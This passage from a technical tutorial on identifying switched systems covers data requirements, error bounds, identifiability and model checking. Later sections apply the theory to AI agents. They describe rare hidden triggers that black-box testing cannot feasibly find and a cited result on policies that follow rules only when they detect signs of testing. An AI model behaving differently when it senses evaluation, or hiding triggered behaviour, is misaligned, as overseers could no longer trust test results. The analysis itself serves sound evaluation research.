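where $X_t$ is the list of past outputs and inputs that the model uses at time $t$. The matrix must have full rank, so that no two sets of coefficients make the same predictions at every reading. Under the tutorial's assumptions, this holds with high probability once the number of readings passes a threshold, the "burn-in time".

A switched system needs more data than this, because the investigator must also work out which readings came from the same mode. *Identification of Switched Linear Systems* gives an example with two modes and no noise. The output is $x_1+x_2$ in mode A and $-2x_1+4x_2$ in mode B. Each mode has two readings, which are enough to determine its two coefficients if the investigator knows which mode produced each reading.

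| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output | True mode | Mode in a rival model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | A | C |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | A | D |
| −2 | −1 | 0 | B | D |
| 1 | −2 | −10 | B | C |

In the rival model, the output is $x_1+5.5x_2$ in mode C and $-0.5x_1+x_2$ in mode D. This model fits all four readings exactly, so the data cannot show which model is right.

A fifth reading, taken from mode A, such as $x_1=2$ and $x_2=1$, removes the ambiguity. Any rival model has only two rules, so one of them must fit at least two of the three readings from A. Those two readings determine its coefficients, so it must be A's rule. A's rule doesn't fit either reading from B, so the other rule must fit both and is therefore B's.

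The same argument works for $S$ modes with $d$ coefficients each. One mode needs enough readings that, however a rival model divides them among $S$ rules, some rule receives at least $d$. The next mode has only $S-1$ rules left to compete for its readings, and so on. The total is

$$\frac{(d-1)S^2+(d+1)S}{2}.$$

Earlier conditions required more data. The table compares the new minimum with Bako's condition for a sparse-optimisation method and Vidal's condition for the algebraic method, which multiplies the mode equations together.

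| Coefficients per mode | Modes | New condition | Bako | Vidal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 8 | 12 | 9 |
| 5 | 5 | 65 | 125 | 251 |
| 10 | 10 | 505 | 1,000 | 184,755 |

The new minimum applies only to noise-free data with a known number of modes. Any $d$ readings from one mode must be enough to determine its coefficients, and no reading may fit two modes equally well. The readings must also be spread suitably across the modes. In the last row, one mode supplies 91 readings, the next 82, and the last ten.

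If the number of modes is unknown, an investigator can choose the number that minimises the average squared error plus a penalty for each extra mode. *Identification of Switched Linear Systems* proves that this finds the right number as the log's length $N$ goes to infinity, if the investigator knows an upper bound on the number and using too few modes always leaves a lasting error. The penalty must shrink as $N$ grows, but more slowly than $1/N$; for example, it could be $1/\sqrt N$ per mode. The proof also assumes that the investigator can find the best fit for each number of modes.

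Exciting each mode separately can also fail when the system has a hidden state. For example, a device might store its input in one mode without displaying it, and display the stored value in the other mode while ignoring its input. If an experimenter clears the memory before testing each mode alone, the output is always zero. The experimenter can see that the output depends on the input only by switching the device from storing to displaying.

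In *On the notion of persistence of excitation for linear switched systems*, Petreczky and Bako (2011) define excitation independently of any identification method. They treat the switching signal as part of the input, and call an input persistently exciting for a system if the response to it determines the response to every other input. For stable linear switched systems, they prove that an infinitely long experiment provides enough data if every finite sequence of modes occurs infinitely often and the continuous input is coloured noise, a random signal whose successive values may be correlated. Two modes can form 128 different sequences of length seven, so going through every sequence can take much longer than going through every mode.

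### How fast the error shrinks

Excitation determines whether the data can identify the rules at all. Finite-sample bounds give the accuracy that a log of a certain length guarantees. Shi, Mazhar and De Schutter (2022), in *Finite-sample analysis of identification of switched linear systems*, study the system $x_{t+1}=A_{s(t)}x_t+e_t$, whose state $x_t$ and mode $s(t)$ the investigator can measure. If $N_i$ readings come from mode $i$ and the state has $d\geq2$ variables, then once $N_i$ is large enough, the error in the estimated matrix $\hat A_i$ satisfies

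$$\lVert \hat A_i-A_i\rVert \le \frac{1}{\sqrt{N_i}}\sqrt{32d\left[\tfrac12\ln(4\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Gamma+1)+\ln\tfrac{5}{\delta}\right]}$$

with probability at least $1-4\delta$. The matrix $\Gamma$ describes how widely the accumulated noise spreads the state.

Halving the bound takes about four times as many readings from that mode, and if the mode occupies 1% of the log, the log needs 100 readings for each one from that mode. The bound is conservative. Suppose a system has two variables and two modes, both modes halve the variables at every step, and one also reverses their signs. The formula requires about 48,000 readings from a mode for an error below 0.1 with 96% probability, whereas ordinary large-sample theory suggests that fewer than 1,000 would usually be enough. The formula is more useful for showing how the error depends on the system than for choosing the length of a log.

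The bound also shows that dwell time matters little once the investigator knows the modes. If the system is stable under any switching sequence, the guaranteed error falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N_i}$, whatever the order of the modes. If each mode is stable but the system needs a minimum dwell time to remain stable, the bound depends on that minimum only logarithmically. Least squares can pool readings from many short visits, so long visits help mainly in finding the switches.

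Unstable modes, in which the state grows, are harder to handle. Shi and colleagues allow them if the system spends enough of every window of $h$ steps in stable modes and does not switch too often. A longer window lets the system stay in unstable modes for longer without a break, and the error bound can then grow in proportion to $\sqrt h$. Experiments on such systems should therefore keep each period in an unstable mode short.

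An investigator who sees only the output, not the full state, needs more data to identify rare modes. *A finite-sample bound for identifying partially observed linear switched systems* (Rácz, Petreczky and Daróczy, 2025) proves that the error still falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$ in a single trace of length $N$ if the system is stable, the switching is random and independent, and the investigator records the switching. The method estimates how the output responds after particular sequences of modes. If the rarest mode has probability $p$ at each step and the state has $d$ variables, the bound contains a factor of up to $1/p^{2d+1}$. With two state variables, this factor can reach 32 for $p=0.5$ and 100,000 for $p=0.1$, because the method may need sequences in which the rare mode occurs five times in a row.

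Both results require a record of the modes, which a black box doesn't normally provide. Rácz and colleagues know of no proof that any method converges to the right linear switched system without some knowledge of the switching signal. *Learning switched non-linear dynamical systems from a single trajectory* (2026) reports that earlier guarantees for learning nonlinear rules from a single trace mainly cover systems that do not switch.

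### Recognising a mode that is already known

An investigator who already has data from each mode may only want to know which one is active now. This takes less data than learning a rule from scratch, especially if the investigator can choose the inputs. In Lauer's two-mode test system, described earlier, both rules predict the same value for an input of 0.8 after an output of 1. But for an input of $-0.8$ they predict $-1.7$ and 1.5, so a single reading identifies the mode. Estimating both of that mode's coefficients would take at least two readings.

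*Data-driven mode detection and stabilization of unknown switched linear systems* (Eising, Liu and colleagues, 2023) turns this idea into a general procedure. The earlier data from each mode define a set of models compatible with that mode, and these sets must not overlap. During operation, new readings define another set, which shrinks with each measurement. The procedure stops as soon as this set overlaps only one of the earlier ones, even if it still contains many models.

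At each step, the algorithm chooses an input that gives new information. Without noise, it needs at most as many steps as there are state variables and inputs combined, and usually far fewer. With noise, the input must make the predictions of two modes differ by more than the noise and the uncertainty about each mode could explain. The algorithm needs measurements of the full state and assumes that the system doesn't switch modes during the test.

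Random inputs also work well when the investigator has a list of candidate models. Sun and Jadbabaie (2024), in *A least-square method for non-asymptotic identification in linear switching control*, consider $M$ known linear systems whose responses differ from one another by at least $2\gamma$. Up to a constant, the number of readings that identifies the right one with probability $1-\delta$ is at most

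$$\frac{\text{noise variance}}{\text{input variance}}\cdot\frac{\ln(M^2/\delta)}{\gamma^2},$$

where the noise includes the lingering effects of earlier disturbances. Increasing the list from ten candidates to 100 raises this by about 60% at $\delta=0.05$, while halving the gap between them quadruples it. The formula does not contain the number of state variables, because the estimate has to be accurate only in the directions that separate pairs of candidates. The usual bound for estimating a whole system does grow with that number.

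### Characteristic samples for automata

The corresponding requirement for learning automata from a log is a characteristic sample. *Passive Learning of Symbolic Automata over Monotonic Algebras* (Habermehl and Loulergue, 2026) defines this, for a particular target behaviour and learning algorithm, as a set of labelled examples from which the algorithm returns an automaton with the right behaviour, and still does if more correctly labelled examples are added.

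For example, a lamp is initially off and has one button. A learner returns the smallest automaton that fits the examples "no presses, off" and "one press, on". Two automata with two states fit, because a second press might turn the lamp off or leave it on. Adding "two presses, off" leaves only one. These three examples form a characteristic sample, since any further observations of the lamp will agree with that automaton.

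The condition about extra examples excludes lucky guesses. Suppose a device accepts whole numbers below 100, and a learner places the threshold halfway between the highest accepted number and the lowest rejected one, rounding up. If the learner knows that the device accepts 80 and rejects 120, it will correctly choose 100. If it then learns that the device also accepts 90, it will change its answer to 105. Once it has seen that the device accepts 99 and rejects 100, it will choose 100, and further examples of the device's behaviour won't change that answer.

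A class of automata is identifiable in the limit if one algorithm has a characteristic sample for every automaton in the class. De la Higuera's polynomial version, set out in *Inferring Symbolic Automata* (2021), also requires the algorithm to run in polynomial time and the sample size to grow at most polynomially with the size of the target's smallest representation. Habermehl and Loulergue add the requirement that the sample can be constructed in polynomial time. This requirement excludes some classes, since *Inferring Symbolic Automata* describes one in which two examples are always enough but no algorithm can find them for every member.

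Ordinary finite automata meet the stricter definition, as do automata with interval guards, for which Habermehl and Loulergue's algorithm has characteristic samples of quadratic size. *Constructing deterministic ω-automata from examples by an extension of the RPNI algorithm* (2021) shows that, under mild conditions, the sequences from a polynomial-time active learner's run can also form a characteristic sample if the teacher always gives the smallest counterexample.

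A small characteristic sample can still be very unlikely to appear in a log. If a device changes mode after one four-digit code, a few well-chosen sequences can describe it, but someone entering random codes would need about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of hitting the right one. If the code is long enough, no feasible amount of random sampling would find it. Habermehl and Loulergue warn that real samples may not contain a characteristic sample, and an investigator cannot check for one directly without knowing the automaton.

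### When the data are sufficient but the search is too slow

Even when a log determines the right model, there may be no quick way to find it. Lauer proves that finding the best fit in switched regression is NP-hard. The proof translates the partition problem, which is to decide whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums, into a switched regression problem. For the list 1, 2 and 3, the translation produces seven readings with three variables each. Six of them fit perfectly only if each coefficient is 1 in one mode and 0 in the other, which assigns each number to a group. The last reading fits only if one group adds up to half the total. A perfect fit therefore exists for 1, 2 and 3, but not for 1, 2 and 4.

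*On the complexity of piecewise affine system identification* (Lauer, 2018) proves that piecewise affine regression is also NP-hard. Unless P equals NP, no exact algorithm for either problem runs in polynomial time on every input. In both proofs, the number of variables grows with the list of numbers, so the difficulty does not come from the length of the log alone.

If the number of variables $d$ and the number of modes $S$ are fixed, exact algorithms exist whose running time is polynomial in the number of readings $N$. A piecewise affine system with one variable and two modes has a single threshold. There are only 101 places to put it among 100 distinct readings, compared with $2^{100}$ ways of labelling the readings freely. With more variables, flat boundaries still allow far fewer labellings than free choice does. In switched regression the labels need not follow such boundaries in the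 inputs, but comparing each reading's errors under the different rules imposes a similar restriction. Leaving aside the cost of fitting the rules, the numbers of labellings grow at most in proportion to

$$N^{dS(S-1)/2}\ \text{(piecewise affine)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad N^{2dS(S-1)}\ \text{(switched)}.$$

With two variables and two modes, the exponents are 2 and 8, so doubling the number of readings multiplies the bounds by 4 and 256 respectively. With four variables and three modes, the exponents are 12 and 48. For 100 readings, $N^{48}$ is $10^{96}$, which is far too many labellings to try. Although the bounds are polynomial, the search is therefore practical only for very small models.

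NP-hardness describes the worst case, and some logs are much easier, as Lauer showed with a global search for two modes. Larger problems usually need the faster methods described earlier, which can return the wrong modes even when the log contains enough information. If the fit is poor, an investigator can test the search separately by simulating a log of the same length from a known system of similar size and checking whether the method recovers that system.

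## When can the modes not be determined at all?

Some questions about a black box can't be answered with any amount of data or computing power. A model is identifiable if unlimited data would rule out every other model except those that only rename its modes. If one investigator calls a thermostat's heating regime mode 1 and another calls it mode 2, their models still make the same predictions. Five modes can be numbered in 120 ways, so anyone comparing two learned models has to match the modes by their rules first. Other ambiguities are more serious because they concern how many modes there are and what switches them.

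### How many modes there are

Yu and colleagues give an example with two short segments, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, 3, 5, 7. One second-order rule fits both:

$$x[\tau]=2x[\tau-1]-x[\tau-2].$$

The rule $x[\tau]=2x[\tau-1]-x[\tau-2]$ fits both segments, because it continues whatever slope a segment starts with. Two first-order rules also fit, $x[\tau]=x[\tau-1]+1$ for the first segment and $x[\tau]=x[\tau-1]+2$ for the second. The system therefore has either two modes or one mode that started with two different slopes.

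More segments might make one answer look simpler without refuting the other. The segment 1, 4, 7, 10 fits the second-order rule, but the first-order explanation would need a third mode. Even a switch in the middle of a trace does not show which answer is right. In the trace 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 9, the second-order rule predicts a 4 where the 5 appears. Two first-order modes would explain this, and so would one second-order mode with a reset that raises the speed by 1.

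The same problem can arise with even simpler rules. Yu and colleagues' other pair of segments is $1, e, e^2, e^3$ and $0, 0, 0, 0$. Both segments fit the first-order rule "multiply the last value by $e$", but the second could also come from a separate mode that uses no past readings and always outputs zero. Dainarx's ordinary grouping test would merge the segments in each pair, and its stricter option would separate them. Yu and colleagues leave the choice to the user because the data often aren't enough to determine which is correct.

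The number of modes thus depends on the class of rules the investigator allows. If the class is broad enough, a single rule describes even the thermostat box that turns on at 18 degrees and off at 22: the heater is on if the room is below 18, or if the heater was already on and the room is below 22. This rule treats the heater's last setting as an ordinary variable instead of a mode.

Mavridis and Johansson point out that a switched affine system with $s$ modes also has equivalent versions with any larger number of modes. The simplest way to build one is to copy a mode. A thermostat model could have one heating mode below 20 degrees and another above it, both with the same equation, and it would fit any log as well as a model with a single heating mode. An investigator can exclude copies by requiring every mode to have a different rule, or can ask for the smallest number of modes that fits.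 But the smallest number may not be the number that a designer built in. One mode is enough to fit the segments 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, 3, 5, 7, even if an engineer had programmed two speeds.

A smooth nonlinear system can also pass for a switching one. Engineers sometimes exploit this deliberately, as Mavridis and Johansson note, by approximating a complicated system with a collection of simpler models. For example, $n$ straight pieces of equal width can follow the curve $y=x^2$ between 0 and 1 with an error of at most

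$$\frac{1}{8n^2}.$$

Four affine pieces fit the readings to within a sensor error of 0.01, but twelve are needed if the error is at most 0.001. An investigator who allows only affine rules will therefore find modes in a system that has none. If the number of pieces keeps rising as the measurements improve, the system may not be piecewise affine, since the number would level off if it were. This evidence is not conclusive, because a smooth curve that rises steeply between two neighbouring readings can't be distinguished from a jump.

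### Theorems that guarantee an answer

Positive results avoid these ambiguities by fixing the class of rules in advance. Several concern the Markov switching model, a hidden Markov model whose outputs also depend on earlier outputs. *On the Identifiability of Switching Dynamical Systems* (Balsells-Rodas, Wang and Li, 2023) studies the case in which the next output depends on the active mode and the last output, with Gaussian noise. It proves that the distribution of the traces determines the number of modes, the rule of each mode and the probability of every sequence of modes, except for the modes' names.

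The theorem requires the modes to have different rules, and the rules to be analytic. An analytic function is so smooth that its values in any small region determine it everywhere. Polynomials are analytic, and so are neural networks built from suitable smooth functions, although the data determine only the network's function, not its individual weights.

A simple case shows why smoothness matters. Suppose the last output was $x$ and the next is either $x$ or $-x$, with equal probability and a little noise. The two modes could have the rules $y=x$ and $y=-x$, or $y=|x|$ and $y=-|x|$. Both models produce the same distribution of traces. The two lines cross at zero, and no data can show which half-line on the left belongs to the same mode as which half-line on the right. The function $|x|$ has a corner at zero and is not analytic, so the theorem's assumptions exclude the second model even if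 it describes the real system.

The Gaussian noise is important too. With $K$ modes and $T$ readings there are $K^T$ possible sequences of modes, each with its own distribution of traces, and the observed distribution is a mixture of these distributions. Yakowitz and Spragins showed in 1968 that such a mixture has only one decomposition if and only if the possible components are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of others. Different Gaussian distributions are linearly independent, so an equal mixture of Gaussians centred on 0 and 3, for instance, differs from every other finite mixture of Gaussians.

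Yes-or-no answers do not have this property. The agent in the earlier example, which refused 5% of requests in mode A and 60% in mode B, had detectable modes only because each mode persisted from one request to the next. If the agent picked its mode at random before every request, with equal probability, its answers would have the same distribution as those of a single-mode agent that refuses 32.5% of the time, and an observer could not tell the two agents apart however many requests they sent.

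Three papers from 2026 extend the theorem. *On the Identifiability of Regime-Switching Models with Multi-Lag Dependencies* (Balsells-Rodas, Matsui and colleagues, 2026) allows the next output to depend on any fixed number of past outputs. This complicates the proof because one output then influences several later ones, so the paper groups the outputs into blocks that each depend only on the one before. *Identifiable Markov Switching Models with Instantaneous Effects and Exponential Families* (Hulsman, Balsells-Rodas and Magliacane, 2026) covers some kinds of non-Gaussian noise, as well as effects that occur between samples. Its example is insulin, which can act on a patient's glucose between a monitor's five-minute readings.

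These results place few restrictions on the pattern of switching, but they assume that it doesn't depend on the outputs. That excludes an ordinary thermostat. Balsells-Rodas, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Identifiable and Consistent Recurrent Switching Dynamical Systems*, let the probability of a switch depend on the system's current state. If the state is visible, Gaussian noise and distinct analytic rules are enough to identify the modes and their rules. Identifying the switching probabilities takes three further assumptions:

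- In some region of states, every mode is more likely to continue than to end.
- For each mode there is a history that makes it more probable than all the others combined, and these histories all end in the same state.
- The switching probabilities are analytic functions of the state.

Their example of the second assumption has three modes that are equally likely at the start. If they are still equally likely just before a reading, and the reading is more than twice as likely under one mode as under either of the others, that mode becomes more probable than the other two combined. The readings favour the right mode by a factor of about 150 with a well-chosen final state, but by only 1.95 with a different one, which is just too small to guarantee that outcome. The theorem needs only one suitable final state, but Balsells-Rodas and colleagues acknowledge that the condition does not extend easily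 to arbitrary nonlinear systems. The third assumption excludes guards with an exact threshold, because the switching probability then jumps from 0 to 1. A slightly smoothed guard, such as the logistic curve in Linderman and colleagues' model, satisfies it.

Several of these assumptions are doubtful for an AI agent. Its outputs are words and commands, not numbers with Gaussian noise, and reducing them to "refused" or "complied" brings back the problem of yes-or-no answers. A language-model agent can react to any part of a long conversation, so a short fixed memory describes it poorly. If a phrase in the agent's input triggers the switch, the switching is not independent of that input. If the phrase affects only one response, the mode also does not tend to persist.

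All the theorems also take the distribution of traces as given, so if the trigger never occurs during testing, even a perfect method will report only one mode.

### Learning only from what happened

Gold's theorem, mentioned earlier, concerns a learner that sees only sequences the system allowed, as in an ordinary event log. The sequences come one at a time, in any order and with repetitions, and every allowed sequence eventually appears. After each one, the learner guesses the complete set of allowed sequences, called a language. The learner identifies the language in the limit if its guess eventually becomes correct and never changes again, even if it can't tell when this has happened.

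As *Unsupervised Language Acquisition* explains, Gold proved that no learner can identify every language in a class from positive examples alone if the class contains all finite languages and at least one infinite one. The regular languages, those that finite automata can describe, form such a class. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) describes the result as covering essentially any interesting collection that contains an infinite language.

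A login system shows why the theorem holds. Suppose it either locks after $n$ attempts or never locks, and the log records only how many attempts it allowed in each session. At first, every session has one attempt. A successful learner must eventually guess that the limit is one, since that may be the true limit. Sessions with two attempts can then start to appear and continue until the learner guesses "two", and the same can happen with three, four and so on. If the learner never guesses one of these limits, it fails for a system with that limit. If it guesses each of them in turn, the log contains sessions of every length, so the system has no limit, but the learner changes its guess infinitely often and never settles on that answer.

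Guessing "no limit" from the start fails for a different reason. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) points out that positive examples can never refute a guess that is too large. A system that locks after five attempts will not produce a session that contradicts "no limit".

Dana Angluin, who later developed L\*, found the exact condition for success in 1980. Every candidate language must have a finite set of examples that no smaller candidate also contains. For a limit of five, one session with five attempts is enough. "No limit" has no such set, because any finite collection of sessions also fits some high enough limit. A finite list of candidates always meets the condition. For example, if the investigator knows that the limit is either ten or less or absent, a session with 11 attempts shows that there is no limit. Until such a session appears, the investigator can guess that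 the limit equals the number of attempts in the longest session so far.

A model that generates realistic traces may still have the wrong modes, because imitating a system is easier than identifying it. *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) proves that, for any countable collection of infinite languages, a learner can eventually produce only new, valid sequences, even when it can't identify the language.

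Gold also showed that negative examples or queries make larger classes learnable. In the login example, an investigator who suspects a limit of five can try a sixth time. Trace frequencies can also help. Alergia uses them, but it has to assume that the traces are random samples, whereas Gold's learner must cope with any order and any number of repetitions.

### The combination lock

Queries can overcome Gold's obstacle, but finding a rare trigger may take far too many of them. Suppose that a system behaves normally unless its input is one secret token (a word or piece of a word that a language model reads) out of 50,000 possible tokens. Each normal response rules out only the token just tried, so earlier responses cannot guide the tester towards the trigger. A blind search therefore takes about 25,000 queries on average, and each further token in the trigger multiplies the number of queries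 by 50,000.

| Tokens in the trigger | Possible triggers | Average queries | Time at 1,000 queries a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 25,000 | 25 seconds |
| 2 | 2.5 billion | 1.25 billion | 14 days |
| 3 | 125 trillion | 62.5 trillion | 2,000 years |

These figures assume that the tester never repeats a query. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives an average of $1/\varepsilon$ queries for random sampling with repeats, where $\varepsilon$ is the chance that one query contains the trigger. For a single token, that is 50,000 queries, twice as many as without repeats.

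The search becomes much easier if the trigger has structure that lets the tester find it in parts. For example, if the first token of a two-token trigger slightly changes the output by itself, the tester can find the tokens one at a time, in about 50,000 queries instead of 1.25 billion. Access to output probabilities makes such small changes easier to detect.

It also helps if a single-token trigger works anywhere in a longer input. A tester who puts 1,000 different tokens in each query can cover the whole vocabulary in 50 queries. About ten more queries, each halving the remaining candidates, then find the token. Triggers based on meaning instead of an exact string are even easier to find. If any of 1,000 related tokens can switch the mode, trying tokens at random finds one after about 50 queries. A tester can also begin with likely triggers, such as names, dates or phrases that are common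 in tests.

Whether any of these shortcuts works depends on the trigger, so the tester can't be sure in advance that one will. Srivastava concludes that, under cryptographic assumptions, some conditional behaviours cannot be detected by any efficient test that relies on queries alone.

### When testing differs from use

A trigger that is rare in tests may be common in use. Srivastava's example is a self-driving car whose test data contain little snow and whose owner lives in a snowy region. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability of the trigger in a random test, $\delta$ its probability in use, and $L$ the difference it makes to the average loss, on a scale from 0 to 1. Srivastava proves that for any method of estimating the average loss in use from $m$ random tests, the expected error in the worst case is at least

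$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m .$$

The last factor is the probability that no test meets the trigger. If none does, a safe system and an unsafe one give the same results and so receive the same estimate, although their losses in use differ by $\delta L$. For example, suppose it snows on one test drive in 1,000 but on half of all drives in use, and an unsafe car always fails in snow. The error is at least 0.11 after 100 test drives, 0.046 after 1,000 and 0.0008 after 5,000. Srivastava leaves open whether any method can reach these minimums. The calculation assumes that the safe and unsafe cars behave identically in all other weather, so any difference there would make the tester's job easier.

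A tester who suspected snow would test in snow. Srivastava therefore also considers a tester who may choose every input but has no idea where the triggers are. If they are scattered so that each new input has the same probability $\varepsilon$ of being one, the minimum error is

$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1-m\varepsilon).$$

This bound is weaker because the trigger here is expected to be as rare in use as in tests, so failing to find it matters less. It also applies only if the system receives far more inputs in use than the tester can try.

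In both cases more tests help, because each has some chance of meeting the trigger. That chance disappears if the system behaves differently whenever it detects a test. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) compares policies that may depend on a signal correlated with testing, such as the format of the questions. Suppose one policy always follows the rules and another follows them only when the signal is present. If every test contains the signal, the two policies produce the same distribution of results, so no number of tests can separate them. The tests can identify only the set of policies that behave alike when the signal is present.

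This limit holds only if the policy can detect the signal and the tester sees nothing but behaviour. It applies whether the system is acting strategically or has merely overfitted to the style of the tests, since both lead to the same results. Tests can still reveal a violation that happens during testing. If the signal is missing from even a small share of the tests, the two policies can give different results on those tests, so running more tests becomes useful again.

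## How is an identified model checked?

Even when the data are sufficient to determine a system's modes, a poor search or a badly chosen setting can produce the wrong model. Investigators therefore have to check each learned model, usually by measuring how well it predicts data that the learner did not use.

### Prediction and free simulation

*A Bird's Eye View of Nonlinear System Identification* (2019) distinguishes two ways to test a model's predictions. In one-step-ahead prediction, the model receives the measured outputs so far and predicts only the next one. In free simulation, it receives the inputs and a starting point, and bases each prediction on its own earlier predictions.

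A low one-step error is weak evidence that a model is correct. On the thermostat log with ten readings per unit of time, a model that always predicts that the next reading will equal the current one is never wrong by more than about 0.32 degrees, even though it has no modes or guards. In free simulation from 22 degrees, the same model stays at 22 and is four degrees off by the time the heater comes on.

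One-step errors stay small because each prediction starts from the latest measurement. *Nonlinear System Identification* (2019) gives the example of a system that follows $y(t)=y(t-1)+u(t)+C$ and a model that leaves out the constant $C$. The one-step error is always $C$, but the simulation error after $t$ steps is $Ct$.

The difference is also large for more realistic models. *Online system identification in a Duffing oscillator by free energy minimisation* (2020) compares a linear model of the oscillator with two nonlinear ones. Their mean squared errors were about 16 or 17 times larger in free simulation than in one-step prediction. The linear model was 2% worse than the best nonlinear one at one-step prediction and 8% worse in simulation. *A critical look at deep neural network for dynamic system modeling* (2023) notes that many recent papers report only the one-step error, and recommends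 checking the simulation error, or at least the error several steps ahead.

One-step errors can also mislead when the model switches between modes. If the investigator assigns each held-out reading to whichever mode fits it best, the test uses the reading itself to select the prediction. Under this test, ten modes with constant outputs of 18.2, 18.6 and so on up to 21.8 degrees would come within 0.2 degrees of every reading in the thermostat log. In free simulation, the model itself determines the mode, so errors in its guards and resets also show.

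The held-out data should be whole traces, because a reading from the middle of a training trace is almost a copy of its neighbours. Traces with different inputs are a harder test. In *Nonlinear System Identification*, one of the test signals for an electronic Duffing oscillator reaches twice the amplitude of the training signal.

Free simulation can also be too strict. Suppose a model is right except that it turns the heater on at 18.2 degrees instead of 18. Each of its cycles ends about 0.17 time units early, so after ten cycles it is half a cycle ahead and its temperatures look badly wrong. Reporting the error at several horizons, such as 1, 10 and 100 steps ahead, shows whether small timing errors are building up. When switching is random, no model can predict exactly when it will happen. The investigator can instead calculate how probable the held-out log is under the model, or compare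 simulated and real dwell times.

### Measures of error

For a measured trajectory $y_t$ and a simulated one $\hat y_t$ with $N$ readings, the usual measures are the maximum and the average error:

$$E_{\max}=\max_t|y_t-\hat y_t|,\qquad E_{\text{avg}}=\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{N}|y_t-\hat y_t| .$$

The maximum error is very sensitive to timing when a system has resets. If a ball hits the floor at 5 metres per second and rebounds at the same speed, a model that predicts the bounce a hundredth of a second late has a velocity error of about 10 metres per second during that interval, though its average error barely changes.

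For changepoints, the Hausdorff distance that Yu and colleagues used is, for true switching times $A$ and estimated times $B$,

$$d(A,B)=\max\Big\{\max_{a\in A}\min_{b\in B}|a-b|,\ \max_{b\in B}\min_{a\in A}|a-b|\Big\}.$$

If the true times are 2.0, 3.3 and 5.3 and the estimates are 2.1, 3.3 and 5.3, the distance is 0.1. If the last estimate is missing, the distance rises to 2.0. It therefore helps to also report the share of true switches with an estimate nearby and the share of estimates with a true switch nearby.

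Agreement between mode labels has to allow for renaming. If $s(t)$ is the true mode and $\hat s(t)$ the estimated one, the agreement is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big[\pi(\hat s(t))=s(t)\big],$$

where $\pi$ runs over all the ways of matching the two sets of names. A model that never detects a mode occupying 1% of the log can still score 99%, so the investigator should also give the agreement for each mode separately.

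The changepoint and label measures require the true modes, which are rarely known outside simulations. For a real black box, an investigator can use the same formulas to compare two learned models with each other.

### Choosing the number of modes

Because extra modes never make the best fit worse, investigators usually add a penalty for them. For a model with likelihood $L$ and $p$ parameters, fitted to $T$ readings, the two most common scores are

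$$\text{AIC}=-2\ln L+2p,\qquad \text{BIC}=-2\ln L+p\ln T .$$

The investigator fits models with different numbers of modes and keeps the one with the lowest score. A third score, the integrated completed likelihood (ICL), replaces $L$, the likelihood of the outputs, with the joint likelihood of the outputs and the most probable mode sequence, so it favours modes whose outputs barely overlap.

Pohle, Langrock and colleagues (2017), in *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models*, tested all three scores on simulated animal step lengths, with one mode for foraging or resting and another for travelling. In each of seven scenarios, the data had one feature that the fitted models ignored. Each scenario had 100 logs of 5,000 readings. They fitted models with two to five modes, using 150 random starting points for each fit. The table gives the percentage of logs for which each score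 correctly selected two modes.

| Feature that the fitted model ignores | AIC | BIC | ICL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37 | 100 | 100 |
| Outliers in 0.5% of readings | 0 | 30 | 58 |
| Heavy-tailed outputs in one mode | 0 | 0 | 26 |
| Switching that varies with the time of day | 0 | 14 | 100 |
| Differences between individuals | 3 | 79 | 96 |
| Dwell times that are not geometric | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Switching that depends on the last two modes | 0 | 2 | 92 |
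| Outputs correlated within a mode | 0 | 5 | 100 |

BIC always chose the right number of modes when the model was correct, but in six of the seven other scenarios it usually chose too many. The extra modes account for whatever the model leaves out. If the data contain outliers, for instance, a third mode can describe only those outliers.

More data can make this worse. In these models, a third mode adds six parameters, so BIC selects it if it raises $\ln L$ by more than $3\ln T$. That threshold is only 0.005 per reading for 5,000 readings, and 0.00065 for 50,000. With a long enough log, BIC will therefore select an extra mode to correct even a slight misfit.

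The scenario with non-geometric dwell times is like a thermostat, whose dwell times vary much less than a hidden Markov model implies. Fitting a hidden Markov model to such a device will probably produce spurious modes.

ICL did best here mainly because the two modes produced clearly different outputs. In further simulations by Pohle and colleagues, where the outputs overlapped, ICL did much worse than BIC. That is a concern for yes-or-no data such as refusals, where both modes produce both answers.

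Cross-validation scores each model by its likelihood on data left out of the fit. This guards against fitting noise, but an extra mode that captures a daily rhythm will still improve predictions of the held-out data. Pohle and colleagues note that cross-validated likelihood behaves like AIC in long logs, and that an earlier simulation study found it no better than BIC at choosing the number of modes. They recommend combining the scores with knowledge of the system and checks of the model's residual errors. If the errors follow a daily pattern, for example, the investigator can add the time of day to the model and count the modes again.

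*Gradient boosting in Markov-switching generalized additive models for location, scale and shape* (2017) also treats such scores as rough guidance. It notes that most papers on Markov-switching regression simply assume two states.

### A null test

A score for each model does not reveal how often the whole procedure would find several modes in a system that has only one. An investigator can measure this by simulation, much as Pohle and colleagues measured overcounting in systems with two:

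1. Fit the best single-mode model to the real log, including its noise, drift, outliers and any correlation between readings.
2. Simulate many logs from that model, with the same length and inputs as the real one.
3. Run the complete procedure on each simulated log, including any cleaning of the data, tuning of thresholds and choice of the number of modes.
4. Count how many of the logs appear to have more than one mode.

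If 30 of 200 simulated logs appear to have several modes, the false-alarm rate is about 15%, and finding two modes in the real log is weak evidence that the system switches modes. If none of 59 simulated logs appear to have several modes, the investigator can be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%.

The test can also take account of how strong the evidence for a second mode is. Suppose that adding a second mode improves the held-out likelihood of the real log by some amount, and that $b$ of $B$ simulated logs improve by at least as much. The p-value is then

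$$\frac{b+1}{B+1},$$

which is 0.01 if none of 99 simulated logs match the real one.

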